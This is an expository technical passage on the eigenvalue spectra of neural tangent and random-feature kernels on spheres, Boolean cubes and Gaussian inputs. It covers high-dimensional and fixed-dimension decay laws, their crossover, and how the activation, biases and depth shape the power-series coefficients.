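Yang and Salman proved the limit for the random-feature kernel and the NTK of an infinitely wide, fully connected network with fixed depth and fixed weight and bias variances. The activation must grow no faster than a polynomial, so ReLU, tanh and erf (the error function) all qualify. The inputs can be uniform on the scaled sphere, standard Gaussian, or uniform on the Boolean cube, where every coordinate is +1 or −1. Yang and Salman showed that, for each fixed k, d^k times the k-th largest distinct eigenvalue tends to κ^(k)(0) as d → ∞, and that d^k/k! + o(d^k) eigenfunctions share that eigenvalue. For Gaussian inputs, κ is the kernel between two inputs of length √d.

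The Boolean cube gives the simplest version of the result. Its points lie on the scaled sphere, and the cosine between two random ones again has mean zero and variance 1/d. The eigenfunctions of degree k are the products of k different coordinates, such as x_1x_2 for k = 2, so there are C(d,k) of them. Squares add nothing new, because x_i² = 1 at every point. Lu and colleagues give an exact formula for smooth kernels that closely resembles the one for the sphere:

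μ_k = d^(−k) E[κ^(k)((W + U_1 + … + U_k)/d)].

Here W is a sum of d − k independent random signs, and each U_i is uniform between −1 and 1. The argument of κ^(k) again concentrates at zero. For κ(t) = t², the formula gives μ_2 = 2/d². The value on the sphere is 2/(d(d+2)), a difference of 2% in 100 dimensions.

Yang and Salman prefer the cube for computation because the integral for μ_k on the sphere is hard to evaluate accurately in high dimensions. The Gegenbauer polynomials in the integral oscillate and, in Yang and Salman's scaling, become very large near t = ±1. On the cube, a short sum of kernel values replaces the integral. The derivative formula also avoids this problem, since κ^(k) varies little over the range where T has most of its probability.

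Gaussian inputs differ from uniformly distributed points on the sphere only in that their lengths vary. For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, this multiplies the kernel by ‖x‖‖x′‖/d, so each eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue is ‖x‖ times a spherical harmonic of the direction of x. Since ‖x‖²/d averages one, the eigenvalues are exactly the same as on the sphere in every dimension. Functions orthogonal to all of these eigenfunctions have eigenvalue zero.

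With biases or a smooth activation, the kernel depends on length in a more complicated way, and each degree has a sequence of eigenvalues whose eigenfunctions depend on length in different ways. Yang and Salman proved that d^k times the largest of these eigenvalues tends to κ^(k)(0), and that d^k times their sum has the same limit, so the remaining eigenvalues of that degree are negligible at order d^(−k). This part of the proof requires the polynomial bound on the activation, which keeps rare inputs of unusual length from affecting the averages.

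Yang and Salman also checked the agreement numerically, using the random-feature kernel of an erf network of depth 2 with weight variance 2 and bias variance 0.001. They computed eigenvalues for degrees zero to five in 16, 32, 64 and 128 dimensions. By 128 dimensions, the eigenvalues for the three distributions were very close at every degree. They computed the Gaussian eigenvalues indirectly, by averaging the kernel over the input length and then finding the eigenvalues of the averaged kernel on the sphere. The check covers one activation at modest depth, and it tests agreement between distributions more directly than it tests the limit.

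They argue that the first few degrees are also the ones that matter in practice. There are 275,584,033 eigenfunctions of degree five or less on the Boolean cube in 128 dimensions. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has about 15 million images, too few even to detect the eigenvalue of degree six in a problem of that dimension.

Yang and Salman's theorem needs a correction because it numbers the distinct eigenvalues by size, counting from zero, and this number equals the degree only if none of the relevant derivatives of κ at zero vanishes. The two-layer ReLU NTK without biases has μ_3 = μ_5 = 0, because t is the only odd power in its series. In high dimension its largest distinct eigenvalues are μ_0, μ_1, μ_2, μ_4 and μ_6. Counting from zero, number four is μ_6, and d⁴μ_6 tends to zero, whereas the theorem gives the limit as κ^(4)(0) = 5/π. Similarly, the random-feature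 kernel of an erf network without biases has no even degrees, so its largest eigenvalue is μ_1. Their separate theorems for the sphere and the cube number the eigenvalues by degree and do not have this problem.

### The two-layer ReLU network in 100 dimensions

For the two-layer ReLU NTK without biases, κ(t) = tκ_0(t) + κ_1(t) simplifies to t + (2t arcsin t + √(1 − t²))/π. Its power series is

κ(t) = 1/π + t + 3t²/(2π) + 5t⁴/(24π) + 7t⁶/(80π) + …

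Using more terms of this series in the exact formula gives the eigenvalues in 100 dimensions:

| Degree k | κ^(k)(0)/100^k | μ_k | N(100,k) | Weight μ_k N(100,k) | Limit b_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.318 | 0.323 | 1 | 0.323 | 0.318 |
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 9.55 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.44 × 10⁻⁵ | 5,049 | 0.477 | 0.477 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 171,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.59 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.50 × 10⁻⁸ | 4,416,225 | 0.066 | 0.066 |
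| 6 | 2.01 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.75 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1,604,922,825 | 0.028 | 0.028 |

The simple estimate κ^(k)(0)/d^k is within 2% of the exact eigenvalue up to degree two. It is 6% too high at degree four and 15% too high at degree six. Two errors partly cancel at degree four. Replacing the product with 100⁴ raises the estimate by 12%, while replacing the average with κ^(4)(0) lowers it by 6%. The degree weights differ from their limits by less than 2% in every row.

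Degrees zero to five have a total weight of 0.323 + 1.000 + 0.477 + 0.066, or about 1.87. The trace is κ(1) = 2, so about 0.13, or nearly 7%, belongs to degree six and above. No eigenvalue in this remainder exceeds 1.75 × 10⁻¹¹. Lu and colleagues prove that μ_(k+2) ≤ μ_k for any kernel whose power series has non-negative coefficients with a finite sum. Each power of t contributes no more to μ_(k+2) than to μ_k, so the eigenvalues never increase along the even degrees or along the odd ones. Neighbouring degrees have no fixed order. For example, the kernel κ(t) = t has μ_1 = 1/d but μ_0 = 0.

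Harmonics of the same degree have the same eigenvalue, however many coordinates they use. Xiao gives the example x_6x_7(x_6² − x_7²), a harmonic of degree four that depends on only two coordinates. In 100 dimensions its eigenvalue is 1.50 × 10⁻⁸, the same as that of x_1x_2x_3x_4. The product x_6x_7 depends on the same two coordinates but has degree two, and its eigenvalue is about 6,300 times larger.

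### What the radius of the sphere changes

The NTK on the scaled sphere is a function of the cosine t, but many kernels are functions of the inner product itself, K(x, x′) = f(⟨x, x′⟩). For inputs of length r the inner product is r²t, so κ(t) = f(r²t), and each derivative in t brings out a factor r². The limit law then becomes

μ_k ≈ r^(2k) f^(k)(0)/d^k.

Doubling the radius r leaves the constant function's eigenvalue almost unchanged, but multiplies a linear function's by about 4 and a quadratic function's by about 16. A larger radius therefore increases the higher-degree eigenvalues relative to the lower-degree ones, though for fixed r the degree-k eigenvalue is still of order d^(-k).

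The exponential kernel f(z) = e^z illustrates this. Lu and colleagues obtain it, up to a constant factor, as the random-feature kernel of an exponential activation on the unit sphere. It has κ(t) = e^(r²t), so b_k = r^(2k)/k! and κ(1) = e^(r²). In the limit of large d, the share of the trace at degree k is e^(−r²) r^(2k)/k!, so the shares form a Poisson distribution with mean r². Degrees zero and one together have 74% of the trace when r = 1 but 9% when r = 2, as the average degree rises from one to four.

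The Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2h²)) behaves the same way. On a sphere of radius r it equals e^(−r²/h²) e^(r²t/h²), so only the ratio r/h affects how the trace divides among degrees.

The approximation fails if the radius r grows too fast with the dimension. The inner product r²t of two random inputs has standard deviation r²/√d, and f^(k) must be nearly constant over that range. For the exponential kernel, this requires r⁴ to be small compared with d. Standardised data, with variance one in each coordinate, has r = √d and therefore r⁴ = d², which is far too large.

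On the Boolean cube we can see exactly what happens then. Yang and Salman give a closed form for the eigenvalues of e^(t/s), where s is a positive constant. With 1/s = r² it simplifies to

μ_k = sinh(r²/d)^k · cosh(r²/d)^(d−k),

so each additional degree multiplies the eigenvalue by tanh(r²/d). For fixed r and large d this factor is close to r²/d, as the d^(−k) law requires. For r² = d it is tanh(1), or about 0.76, in every dimension, and the eigenvalues hardly distinguish one degree from the next. In 100 dimensions the trace then centres on degree 43, with a standard deviation of 5, and the degrees that a dataset of realistic size could identify have almost no weight. Dividing the inner product by d before applying f avoids this, and the NTK has that division built into its pre-activations.

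The radius can still affect a network if its activation is smooth. Inputs of length r give the pre-activation a variance of r²/d, and each derivative of the random-feature kernel with respect to t contributes one factor of this variance. On the unit sphere the variance is 1/d, so κ^(k)(0) is of order d^(−k) or smaller, and μ_k is at most of order d^(−2k). These small eigenvalues correspond to the nearly linear network described in the first section. A ReLU network without biases avoids this problem because the radius only rescales its kernel.

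### Why the spectrum is a staircase

If we list the eigenvalues of the ReLU NTK in 100 dimensions from largest to smallest, repeating each one for every harmonic that has it, they form long flat runs separated by sudden drops:

| Position in the list | Degree | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.323 |
| 2 to 101 | 1 | 0.0100 |
| 102 to 5,150 | 2 | 9.44 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5,151 to 4,421,375 | 4 | 1.50 × 10⁻⁸ |
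| 4,421,376 to 1,609,344,200 | 6 | 1.75 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Rotation symmetry makes all eigenvalues of the same degree equal, so each degree forms a flat step. When neither degree is missing, the step for degree k + 1 is about d/(k + 1) times longer than the step for degree k, and lower by a factor of order d. The length of a step times its height is the degree weight, which stays near b_k as d grows. Where a degree is missing, as degree three is here, the drop spans two degrees and is a factor of order d^2.

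The steps are less distinct in low dimensions. For the same kernel in 10 dimensions, μ_0 is only 3.7 times μ_1, and μ_1 is about 12 times μ_2. In 100 dimensions these ratios are 32 and 106, and they continue to grow in proportion to d.

The limit law alone does not prove that the list begins with complete steps in this order. It applies to one fixed degree at a time, and there are infinitely many degrees, so some very high degree might still have a large eigenvalue at every finite d. Lu and colleagues rule this out with the inequality μ_(k+2) ≤ μ_k. It implies that every eigenvalue of degree m or above is at most the larger of μ_m and μ_(m+1), and the trace bound makes both of these at most of order d^(−m). If b_(m−1) is positive, they are all below μ_(m−1) once d is large enough. Lu and colleagues' theorem assumes that κ is smooth up to t = ±1 and that its first several coefficients are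 positive. Neither assumption holds for the two-layer ReLU NTK, but the inequality and the trace bound need only non-negative coefficients with a finite sum, so the argument still applies once the missing degrees are skipped.

Classical theory describes a kernel's spectrum by how its jth largest eigenvalue, λ_j, falls as j grows, usually as a power of j. For the ReLU NTK in a fixed dimension d, Lu and colleagues quote the result that λ_j lies between C_1(d) j^(−d/(d−1)) and C_2(d) j^(−d/(d−1)), where C_1 and C_2 depend only on d. In 100 dimensions both bounds are nearly proportional to 1/j, but the product jλ_j is far from constant. It falls from 1.01 at j = 101 to 0.0096 at j = 102, climbs back to 0.49 at j = 5,150, then drops to 0.00008 at j = 5,151. C_1(100) and C_2(100) must therefore differ by a factor of more than 10,000, so the bounds give little information about the first few million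 eigenvalues.

On a staircase, thousands or millions of eigenfunctions have the same eigenvalue, and no function of a given degree is easier for the kernel to learn than another, so the number of examples needed rises in jumps from one degree to the next. Under a smooth power law, each increase in the number of examples would instead let the kernel learn a few more eigenfunctions.

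## High degrees in fixed dimension: polynomial decay and where the two laws meet

The estimate μ_k ≈ κ^(k)(0)/d^k holds when the degree k is small compared with the dimension d. When d is fixed and k grows, the eigenvalues of the ReLU NTK instead fall as k^(−d), so the degree is now the base and the dimension is in the exponent. High-degree eigenvalues depend on how smooth κ is at t = 1 and t = −1, where the inputs are identical or opposite, rather than on its derivatives at t = 0.

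### Why the endpoints decide the decay

The circle (d = 2) is the easiest case. Its degree-k harmonics are cos kθ and sin kθ, so μ_k is a Fourier coefficient of κ(cos θ). For example, the function √(1 − t²) becomes |sin θ| on the circle, with corners at θ = 0 and θ = π. Its coefficient for even k is −2/(π(k² − 1)), which shrinks only as 1/k². The coefficients of an infinitely differentiable function shrink faster than any power of 1/k.

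In higher dimensions, fix one input x and treat the kernel as a function of the other input x′. The power series of κ converges for |t| < 1, so this function is smooth everywhere except possibly at x′ = x and x′ = −x. On the unit sphere, 1 − t = r²/2, where r is the distance between the inputs, so a term (1 − t)^ν in the kernel is proportional to r^(2ν). When ν is a whole number, r^(2ν) is a polynomial in the coordinates, which is smooth. When ν = 1/2, it is the distance itself, whose graph has a sharp point at x. The sphere has d − 1 dimensions, and the Fourier transform of r^(2ν) in d − 1 dimensions falls as frequency to the power −(d − 1) − 2ν. If we treat the degree k as the frequency, μ_k should be of order k^(−d−2ν+1).

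Bietti and Bach proved this. Suppose that κ is smooth between the endpoints and that, for small ε > 0,

κ(1 − ε) = p_1(ε) + c_1 ε^ν + smaller terms

κ(−1 + ε) = p_(−1)(ε) + c_(−1) ε^ν + smaller terms,

where p_1 and p_(−1) are polynomials and ν is positive but not an integer. Then, for fixed d and k → ∞,

μ_k ~ (c_1 + c_(−1)) C(d,ν) k^(−d−2ν+1) for even k

μ_k ~ (c_1 − c_(−1)) C(d,ν) k^(−d−2ν+1) for odd k.

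The signs differ because P_k(−1) is 1 for even k and −1 for odd k. If the bracket is zero for even k or for odd k, the corresponding eigenvalues fall faster than the stated power. If κ is smooth at both ends, as it is for the Gaussian kernel and for networks with smooth activations such as tanh, all the eigenvalues fall faster than any power of k. The theorem also requires that the expansions can be differentiated term by term, as they can for the ReLU kernels.

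The proof starts from the fact that a degree-k harmonic is an eigenfunction of the Laplacian on the unit sphere, with eigenvalue −k(k + d − 2). Each round of integration by parts therefore gains a factor of 1/(k(k + d − 2)) and puts two more derivatives on κ. This can continue only until the derivatives become too singular at the endpoints, and it yields the bound k^(−d−2ν+3), which is too weak by a factor of k². Bietti and Bach close the gap by subtracting multiples of (1 − t²)^ν and t(1 − t²)^ν that match the singular terms of κ. They compute the eigenvalues of these two functions exactly, and the remainder is smooth enough for the weak bound to suffice. (Their lemma on the two functions misprints the exponent as −d−2ν−1, but its proof has the correct −d−2ν+1.)

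For ReLU networks, the two arc-cosine kernels have the expansions

κ_0(1 − ε) = 1 − (√2/π) ε^(1/2) + …

κ_1(1 − ε) = 1 − ε + (2√2/(3π)) ε^(3/2) + …

The two-layer random-feature kernel is κ_1, so ν = 3/2 and μ_k is of order k^(−d−2). The NTK also contains tκ_0(t), which comes from the hidden weights, so its ν is 1/2 and its μ_k is of order k^(−d). Bietti and Mairal had already found both rates for two-layer networks, at degrees of the parity whose eigenvalues do not vanish.

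They also describe how the square root affects the smoothness of the learned function. The features of two inputs with inner product t are a distance √(2κ(1) − 2κ(t)) apart, and a function with ‖f‖_K = 1 can differ between the inputs by at most this distance. For the random-feature kernel on the unit sphere, the feature distance is at most the distance r between the inputs, so the function's slope is at most one. For the NTK, the feature distance is of order √r when r is small, so functions of norm one can be arbitrarily steep. Training the hidden weights thus gives a kernel that approximates rough functions better but guarantees less smoothness.

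### Depth and the Laplace kernel

The Laplace kernel exp(−c‖x − x′‖), a standard kernel that predates the NTK, has the form exp(−c′√(1 − t)) on the sphere. It also has ν = 1/2, so its eigenvalues also fall as k^(−d).

Geifman et al. (2020), in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, established this match before the general theorem was available. They studied ReLU networks with biases initialized at zero; including the biases makes every eigenvalue positive. They proved upper and lower bounds of order k^(−d) for two layers, but only the lower bound for deeper networks. Numerically, the eigenvalues of a six-layer NTK and the Laplace kernel had the same slopes on logarithmic axes, −1.94 on the circle (−2 in theory) and −2.75 on the sphere in three dimensions (−3 in theory).

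Without the missing upper bound, the results of Geifman and colleagues left open whether a deep NTK has a larger function space than the Laplace kernel. A kernel's function space, or RKHS (reproducing kernel Hilbert space), is the set of functions with finite norm ‖f‖_K. Components with small eigenvalues add the most to this norm, so slower eigenvalue decay admits more functions. *Beyond ReLU* (2025) states that the eigenvalues' asymptotic decay and the set of nonzero eigenvalues together determine which functions belong to the space.

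Chen and Xu (2020), in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*, proved that the Laplace kernel's space contains every function in the NTK's space at any fixed depth. They showed that the coefficient of t^n is of order n^(−3/2) for the Laplace kernel and at most of that order for the NTK. Subtracting the NTK from a large enough multiple of the Laplace kernel therefore leaves only non-negative coefficients. By Schoenberg's theorem the difference is positive definite, which implies the inclusion.

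Bietti and Bach obtained the decay for deep networks independently, and their expansions show why depth leaves the exponent unchanged. Near t = 1 we have κ_1(1 − ε) ≈ 1 − ε, so a ReLU layer hardly changes the small angle between two similar inputs. The next layer receives almost the same ε and adds another square-root term. For L layers of weights, the kernels are

Θ_L(1 − ε) = L − (L(L − 1)/2)(√2/π) ε^(1/2) + …

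R_L(1 − ε) = 1 − ε + (L − 1)(2√2/(3π)) ε^(3/2) + …

Depth therefore changes only the constants. For even degrees, the constant in front of k^(−d) is 1.75 times as large with three layers as with two, and about 22 times as large with ten. Part of that growth comes from the trace, which is 2 with two layers and 10 with ten. When each constant is divided by its kernel's trace, the ten-layer constant is about 4.5 times the two-layer one.

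The result is specific to activations like the ReLU. With a step activation, which outputs only zero or one, the random-feature kernel applies κ_0 repeatedly, and each extra layer takes another square root of ε. With L layers, ν = 1/2^(L−1), so depth slows the decay.

Bietti and Bach tested their conclusions on synthetic data in four dimensions and on two image collections. One synthetic target was a discontinuous function, equal to one on a cap of the sphere and zero elsewhere. All the kernels approximated it at a similar rate when the penalty λ could be small enough. When they restricted λ to larger values, the NTK and the Laplace kernel did better at large sample sizes, which fits their slower decay. On MNIST, with 50,000 training images, NTKs of two to five layers had test accuracies between 98.46% and 98.53%, and the Laplace kernel reached 98.39%. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection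 of clothing images, the NTKs scored between 90.50% and 90.65%.

The image results agree with the theory but are a weak test of it. Each image has 784 coordinates, and the sphere in 784 dimensions has 307,719 harmonics of degree two, about six times the number of training examples. If the images were uniform on that sphere, the kernels could not even fit a general quadratic function, and the decay at high degrees would hardly affect their accuracy.

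### What equal function spaces do and do not imply

When two kernels have the same function space, their norms differ by at most a constant factor. In a fixed dimension, the Laplace kernel and the ReLU NTK (with biases, so that no degree is missing) therefore have the same guaranteed learning rates, up to constant factors, as the number of examples grows.

Those factors can depend on both depth and dimension. On the circle, the common function space consists of functions whose first derivative has a finite mean square. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) shows that even there, the norm for a network of depth D matches the standard norm only up to a factor of 1/D.

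Kernels with the same function space can also have very different low-degree eigenvalues. The kernel exp(−c√(1 − t)) has the same function space for every c > 0. As the dimension grows, its degree weights approach e^(−c) for the constant function and (c/2)e^(−c) for the linear functions. These two degrees account for 55% of the trace when c = 1 but only 2.4% when c = 5, where each linear eigenvalue is about 11 times smaller than for c = 1. Geifman and colleagues note that the eigenvalues of the NTK and the Laplace kernel differ even after correcting for shift and scale, and that the best-fitting c grows with the depth of the network.

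Their tests on real data show that similar accuracy is weak evidence of similar function spaces. Over 90 small classification datasets, the NTK averaged 81.95% accuracy and a Laplace kernel rescaled by input length averaged 81.74%. A Gaussian kernel rescaled the same way averaged 81.46%, even though its eigenvalues fall exponentially and its function space contains only infinitely smooth functions.

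### Decay by rank, on the sphere and elsewhere

To compare k^(−d) with the classical power laws, we need to convert it into a law for λ_j, the jth largest eigenvalue. For fixed d and large k, N(d,k) is about 2k^(d−2)/(d − 2)!, and the total number of harmonics up to degree k grows as k^(d−1). The eigenvalue at rank j therefore belongs to a degree of order j^(1/(d−1)), and k^(−d) becomes j^(−d/(d−1)), the rate that Lu and colleagues quote. More generally, an endpoint term with exponent ν gives

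λ_j of order j^(−1−2ν/(d−1)).

| Kernel | ν | Decay by degree | Decay by rank, d = 3 | Decay by rank, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU NTK, any fixed depth | 1/2 | k^(−d) | j^(−1.50) | j^(−1.01) |
| Laplace | 1/2 | k^(−d) | j^(−1.50) | j^(−1.01) |
| ReLU random-feature, any fixed depth | 3/2 | k^(−d−2) | j^(−2.50) | j^(−1.03) |

The exponent also measures smoothness. A Sobolev space of order m contains, roughly, the functions whose derivatives up to order m have finite mean square. On a region with D dimensions, its eigenvalues fall as j^(−2m/D) (*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, 2024). The sphere's surface has D = d − 1, so the NTK's decay corresponds to m = d/2. In 100 dimensions, a function in the NTK's space must have derivatives up to order 50 with finite mean square.

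Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel*, extended the law by rank from uniform data on a sphere to inputs spread over ordinary space. They write the rate as i^(−(d+1)/d), where i is the rank and their d is the dimension of the sphere's surface. The surface of a sphere in d dimensions has dimension d − 1, so their rate agrees with j^(−d/(d−1)).

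Their extension uses the bias in the first layer, which acts like an extra input coordinate equal to one. Rescaling (x, 1) to unit length sends every point of d-dimensional space to the upper half of a sphere in d + 1 dimensions. There the NTK becomes a dot-product kernel, apart from an added constant and factors that depend on the length of each input. Li and colleagues prove that restricting such a kernel to part of the sphere, or weighting its points unevenly, changes the eigenvalues by no more than constant factors. The rate i^(−(d+1)/d) therefore holds in d-dimensional space for any input density that is regular enough and at most a constant times (1 + ‖x‖²)^(−(d+3)/2), which includes Gaussian densities. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reaches a matching result for bounded regions of p-dimensional space, where the NTK's function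 space is the Sobolev space of order (p + 1)/2, with constants that depend on p and on the region's size and shape.

### One formula for both limits

For the two-layer ReLU NTK without biases, a single exact formula contains both the d^(−k) law and the k^(−d) law. The kernel's second derivative is a sum of two powers of 1 − t²:

κ″(t) = (2(1 − t²)^(−1/2) + (1 − t²)^(−3/2))/π.

Bietti and Bach's method expresses the eigenvalues of (1 − t²)^ν through gamma functions, and it also works for these negative powers. By the derivative formula, μ_k in d dimensions is the degree-(k − 2) eigenvalue of κ″ in d + 4 dimensions, divided by d(d + 2). Combining the two gives, for every even k,

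μ_k = (Γ(d/2)²/(8π²)) · (k(k + d − 2) + d + 1) · [Γ((k−1)/2)/Γ((k+d+1)/2)]².

If k stays fixed and d grows, this approaches κ^(k)(0)/d^k. If d stays fixed and k grows, it approaches

(2^(d−1) Γ(d/2)²/π²) · k^(−d).

The following values for 10 dimensions compare the two approximations with the exact eigenvalue:

| Degree k | Exact μ_k | κ^(k)(0)/d^k | Large-k law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.57 × 10⁻³ | 9.55 × 10⁻³ | 29.2 |
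| 4 | 9.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.59 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.85 × 10⁻² |
| 10 | 1.47 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.86 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.99 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 2.03 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁵⁴ | 2.99 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

At k = 10, where the degree equals the dimension, both approximations are more than 20 times too large. Stirling's approximation to the gamma function shows why the change happens there. When k and d are both large,

μ_k ≈ (2/π) · k^(k−1) d^(d−1)/(k + d)^(k+d−1).

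This expression is symmetric in k and d, so swapping them turns the d^(−k) law for k far below d into the k^(−d) law for k far above d. The two laws meet at k = d. Even at k = d = 10, the expression is only 17% too low.

Raising the degree k by two multiplies the eigenvalue by about (k/(k + d))². This factor is tiny when k is far below d, so the eigenvalues there fall in steep steps. The factor is about 1/4 at k = d and approaches one when k is far above d, so the steps merge into a smooth curve.

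Both simple laws are inaccurate near the crossover. The low-degree law is accurate only when k² is small compared with d, and by the same symmetry the high-degree law is accurate only when k is large compared with d². In 10 dimensions, the high-degree law is still 47% too high at k = 100 but within about 4% at k = 1,000.

The degree weights change much less at the crossover, because the number of harmonics grows almost as fast as the eigenvalue shrinks. For large k, the weight of an even degree falls as k^(−3/2) while k is well below d, and as k^(−2) once k is well above d.

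### The two-regime bound of Cao and colleagues

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, tried to cover both regimes with one lower bound for the two-layer ReLU NTK. They use d for the dimension of the sphere's surface, so their inputs have d + 1 coordinates, and Ω(·) means "at least a constant times". Their theorem states that μ_0 = μ_1 = Ω(1), that μ_k = 0 for odd k ≥ 3, and that for even k ≥ 2

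μ_k = Ω(d^(d+1) k^(k−1) / (k+d)^(k+d)).

The theorem's bound is the maximum of three expressions, and this one is always the largest. Cao and colleagues simplify the bound to μ_k = Ω(k^(−d−1)) when k is much larger than d, and μ_k = Ω(d^(−k+1)) when d is much larger than k.

The bound for large k agrees with the k^(−d) law once we allow for the paper's convention. The high-dimensional bound is too large by a factor of d, because the trace bound limits μ_k to order at most d^(−k). For example, there are d + 1 linear harmonics, so μ_1 is at most κ(1)/(d + 1) and cannot stay above a positive constant as d grows.

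The extra factor comes from a formula for the harmonic coefficients of the ReLU and its derivative, which Cao and colleagues take from earlier work by Francis Bach. The formula has the prefactor (d − 1)/(2π), but their own definition of the coefficients has a ratio of surface areas that grows only as √d. The eigenvalues contain the squares of these coefficients, so the discrepancy of order √d becomes a factor of order d. This factor is constant when d is fixed, so the large-k bound still holds.

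They had good reason to want a second bound. In 100 dimensions, k^(−d) for k = 2 is 2^(−100), about 8 × 10⁻³¹, while the actual quadratic eigenvalue is 9.44 × 10⁻⁵.

### Why fixed-dimension rates say little in hundreds of dimensions

The fixed-dimension law fails at low degrees even when its constant is included. In 100 dimensions the constant in front of k^(−100) is about 2.4 × 10¹⁵⁴, so at k = 2 the law gives an eigenvalue of about 10¹²⁴ for a kernel whose eigenvalues add up to 2. The crossover is at degree 100, which has about 3 × 10⁵⁸ harmonics, more than any dataset could determine coefficients for.

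The geometry of the inputs leads to the same conclusion. The smoothness of κ at t = 1 describes how the kernel behaves on inputs that are close together, and random inputs in high dimension almost never are. In 100 dimensions, only about one pair in 20 million forms an angle below 60 degrees. 10,000 examples form about 50 million pairs, so we expect only two or three that close.

The differences between kernels also shrink as the dimension grows. The eigenvalues of the NTK and the random-feature kernel fall as j^(−1.50) and j^(−2.50) in three dimensions, but as j^(−1.01) and j^(−1.03) in 100 dimensions. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues fall faster than any power in every fixed dimension, but at low degrees k they scale as d^(−k), like the NTK's, as long as the kernel's width stays fixed relative to the sphere's radius.

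Learning rates derived for fixed dimension become very pessimistic when the dimension is large. For target functions with r derivatives on a d-dimensional region, the best guaranteed squared error with n examples falls as n^(−2r/(2r+d)), as *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* also notes. With r = 1 and d = 100, halving that error takes 2⁵¹ times as many examples. The guarantee has to hold for every function of that smoothness, including those made mostly of very high-degree components, whereas a linear function in 100 dimensions has only 100 coefficients.

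## How activation, biases and depth shift weight between degrees

At low degrees, μ_k is close to k! b_k/d^k, so a network's design affects these eigenvalues only through the power-series coefficients b_k. The activation, the biases and the number of layers all change these coefficients, and some choices set one or more of them to zero.

### From the activation to the power series

Hermite polynomials h_k connect the activation to the coefficients. They are orthonormal for a standard Gaussian variable z: the average of h_j(z)h_k(z) is one if j = k and zero otherwise. *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2021) lists the first few:

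h_0(z) = 1, h_1(z) = z, h_2(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, h_3(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6.

Any activation with a finite mean square under z is a sum σ(z) = Σ_k a_k h_k(z), with a_k = E[σ(z)h_k(z)]. (These a_k depend only on σ and have nothing to do with the network's output weights.)

On the scaled sphere, a random neuron's pre-activations z and z′ at two inputs are standard Gaussians with correlation t. For such a pair,

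E[h_j(z) h_k(z′)] = t^k if j = k, and 0 otherwise.

To see this, start from the generating function exp(sz − s²/2) = Σ_k s^k h_k(z)/√k!. Multiply it by the same function of z′ with u in place of s. The average of the product is exp(sut), and comparing the powers of s and u on both sides gives the result. Expanding E[σ(z)σ(z′)] term by term then gives the random-feature kernel:

κ(t) = Σ_k a_k² t^k.

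The hidden weights add t·E[σ′(z)σ′(z′)] to the NTK. The derivative of h_k is √k h_(k−1), so E[σ′(z)σ′(z′)] = Σ_k k a_k² t^(k−1), and the extra factor t restores the power to k. The NTK of a two-layer network is therefore

κ(t) = Σ_k (k + 1) a_k² t^k.

Murray, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion*, obtain this as the simplest case of a series for networks of any depth. They also computed how the coefficients divide among degrees for four activations without first-layer biases:

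| Activation | Degree 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 43.9% | 33.3% | 15.9% | 0 | 2.2% | 0 | 4.6% |
| Tanh | 41.4% | 50.1% | 0 | 6.0% | 0 | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Sigmoid | 91.6% | 8.2% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 | 0.02% | 0.003% |
| Gaussian bump | 95.8% | 0 | 2.9% | 0 | 0.9% | 0 | 0.4% |

Their kernels include a constant that raises the variance of each layer's output to one, which inflates the weight at degree zero. Without this constant, the ReLU's share at degree zero falls to 15.9%.

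The zeros come from symmetry. Tanh is an odd function, so its even-degree Hermite coefficients are zero. The sigmoid is an odd function plus a constant, so its only nonzero even-degree coefficient is at degree zero. The Gaussian bump is an even function, so a network that uses it without biases cannot learn a linear function.

### The missing odd degrees of the ReLU

The ReLU, max(z, 0) = z/2 + |z|/2, is the sum of a linear function and an even one. Its Hermite coefficients are therefore zero for odd k ≥ 3, which is why the two-layer NTK without biases has no odd degrees above one.

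This limitation does not depend on the kernel approximation. Each hidden neuron computes a linear function of x plus an even one, so any weighted sum of neurons also has this form. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues proved in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) that the function computed by a bias-free two-layer ReLU network of any width has no components of odd degree three or higher, whatever its weights are.

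They also tested this by training networks with 4,000 hidden units on 1,001 points on the circle, labelled by a single frequency, until the error fell to 5% of its starting value. The networks without biases learned the even frequencies. For odd frequencies of three and above, the researchers stopped training after 1,800 iterations because the error had barely changed. On the sphere in three dimensions, with 16,000 hidden units, they stopped training on the odd degrees after 40,000 iterations for the same reason. With a bias added, the networks on both the circle and the sphere learned the odd degrees at a rate similar to the even ones.

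A bias-free network can fit samples of an odd-frequency function without learning the function. In another test, Basri and colleagues fitted 51 points of cos 3θ exactly by optimising only the output weights of a bias-free network with 2,000 hidden units. The fit used only even frequencies and was badly wrong between the points. An even function must take equal values at opposite points of the circle, where cos 3θ takes opposite values, but it can still fit a finite sample that contains no opposite pairs.

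### How a bias restores them

Suppose each hidden neuron has a trainable bias that starts at zero and enters the pre-activation with coefficient one. The output's derivative with respect to this bias contains σ′(z), so the bias adds E[σ′(z)σ′(z′)] to the kernel, without the factor t. The coefficient of t^k becomes

(k + 1)(a_k² + a_(k+1)²).

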